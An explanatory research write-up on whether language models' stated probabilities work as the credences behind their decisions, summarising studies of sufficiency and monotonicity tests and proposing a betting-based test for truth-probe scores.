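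A model's choices can be predictable even when it describes them poorly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options such as two drugs with different strengths. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the formula's top attribute only 61% of the time.

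### Two conditions that need no utilities

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind a model's decisions, without assuming anything about how the model weighs errors. Its first condition, sufficiency, requires that the decision add no information about the truth once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have the disease, but only 12 of the other 60 do, the stated probability is calibrated, but sufficiency fails because the model's decisions draw on information that the probability leaves out.

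The second condition, monotonicity, requires that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model moves towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Both conditions hold if and only if a roughly rational agent whose beliefs matched the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions.

Four models made decisions on four medical tasks, and sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. The failures were fairly small for GPT-5. Adding its decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for a small Llama 4 model. Monotonicity held strictly in nine combinations and clearly failed in one.

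These conditions can't determine the numerical scale of a credence. If we squared every stated probability, the new numbers would preserve the same information and ranking, so they would meet the conditions whenever the old ones did.

Sufficiency is also too easy for a truth probe. Suppose a perfect probe returns P(true | h), and the model's choice a depends on the claim only through the activation h. Then:

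P(true | h, a) = P(true | h)

Once we know the probe's score and the payoffs, nothing else we know about the model's confidence should help predict its choice. This requirement is more useful than requiring that the choice add no information about the truth once we know the score, because an outside observer's best estimate would meet that requirement whatever the model believes.

### One number behind sixteen answers

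Smolin and Wilder included a similar requirement in their study of nine models. For each of 500 cases in three areas, they asked a model 16 separate questions. The cases concerned whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment gave a higher result. Three of the questions asked how likely the claim was, and 13 asked for decisions.

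Twelve of the decisions specified the stakes in one of three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%, told that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless screening, or offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. Someone who takes these stakes at face value should start to screen or accept the bet at the same credence, 0.20, in all three cases.

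Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers about a case. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and each decision j follows:

log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j × log[z / (1 − z)]

They inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, z ranked the cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. The predictions also worked well for subjects and descriptions of the stakes that they had left out when fitting the formula. In the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of z's predictive power.

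Weaker models showed framing effects, often needing a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose fitted thresholds were also close to the instructed ones. This helps separate credence from utility. An instruction to act at 20% involves no points, so a model that follows it reveals its credence but not its utilities. If it also accepts the equivalent bet at the same z, it is probably taking the points at face value.

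Smolin and Wilder's results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues and Pal and colleagues. This may be partly because Smolin and Wilder included newer models and asked for reasoning before every answer. They also had models make decisions about patients, players and experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues gave models the option not to answer, which may conflict with a trained habit of always answering.

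Reasoning also changed the beliefs. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same reasoning. A probe applied before the reasoning therefore can't fully predict the decision.

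### A test for a probe score

A researcher could combine these methods to test a truth probe. After letting the model reason about a claim, she would present the claim as a statement and record the probe's log-odds, z, before mentioning any stakes. She would then run separate continuations from that point with different bets, costs and thresholds.

First, z must predict whether the model accepts bets with different payoffs. If a bet wins 1 point when a claim is true and loses λ points when it is false, the model should be equally likely to accept and refuse when z equals log λ. If the regularization penalty used to train the probe has rescaled z, the experimenter could fit one correction on claims about cities and use the same correction for claims about medicines and sums.

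The second is that z includes everything relevant to the decision, so adding the stated probability, the token probability or the model's other choices shouldn't improve the predictions. An observer's estimate should fail this test when the model is confidently mistaken, because it will predict the wrong bets and adding the model's other choices will improve the predictions.

The third is that changing the state changes the choices by the right amount. If a push lowers z by 0.69, the odds should halve, and so should the largest penalty the model risks on the claim. But giving twice as much weight to losses would have the same effect on this bet, so she needs the opposite bet as well. Here are the predictions for a model that starts with a credence of 0.80 and takes points at face value:

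| What the push does | Most it risks on the claim | Most it risks on the negation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 points | 0.25 points |
| Halves the odds of the claim | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Doubles the weight of losses | 2 points | 0.125 points |

If a push lowers the model's credence in the claim, the model should bet less on the claim and more against it, whereas a push that only makes the model more cautious would reduce both bets.

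Researchers have done parts of this test, but mostly with other measures of confidence:

| Requirement | Closest result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices across payoffs | Smolin and Wilder, using models' answers | Use a probe score instead |
| Leave out nothing relevant | One hidden number was enough for Smolin and Wilder | Check whether the probe score is that number |
| Shift choices by the right amount | Truth directions changed labels, and a margin-based vector changed abstention | Steer along a truth direction, vary the stakes and offer bets on both sides |

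The test also needs a model whose activations are accessible, and the developers of many leading models don't provide that access. If a weak model's choices depend heavily on how a question describes the stakes, even a perfect readout of its credence would predict those choices poorly. The nine models Smolin and Wilder studied include GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, so a researcher could run the test on a model whose choices Smolin and Wilder have already measured.
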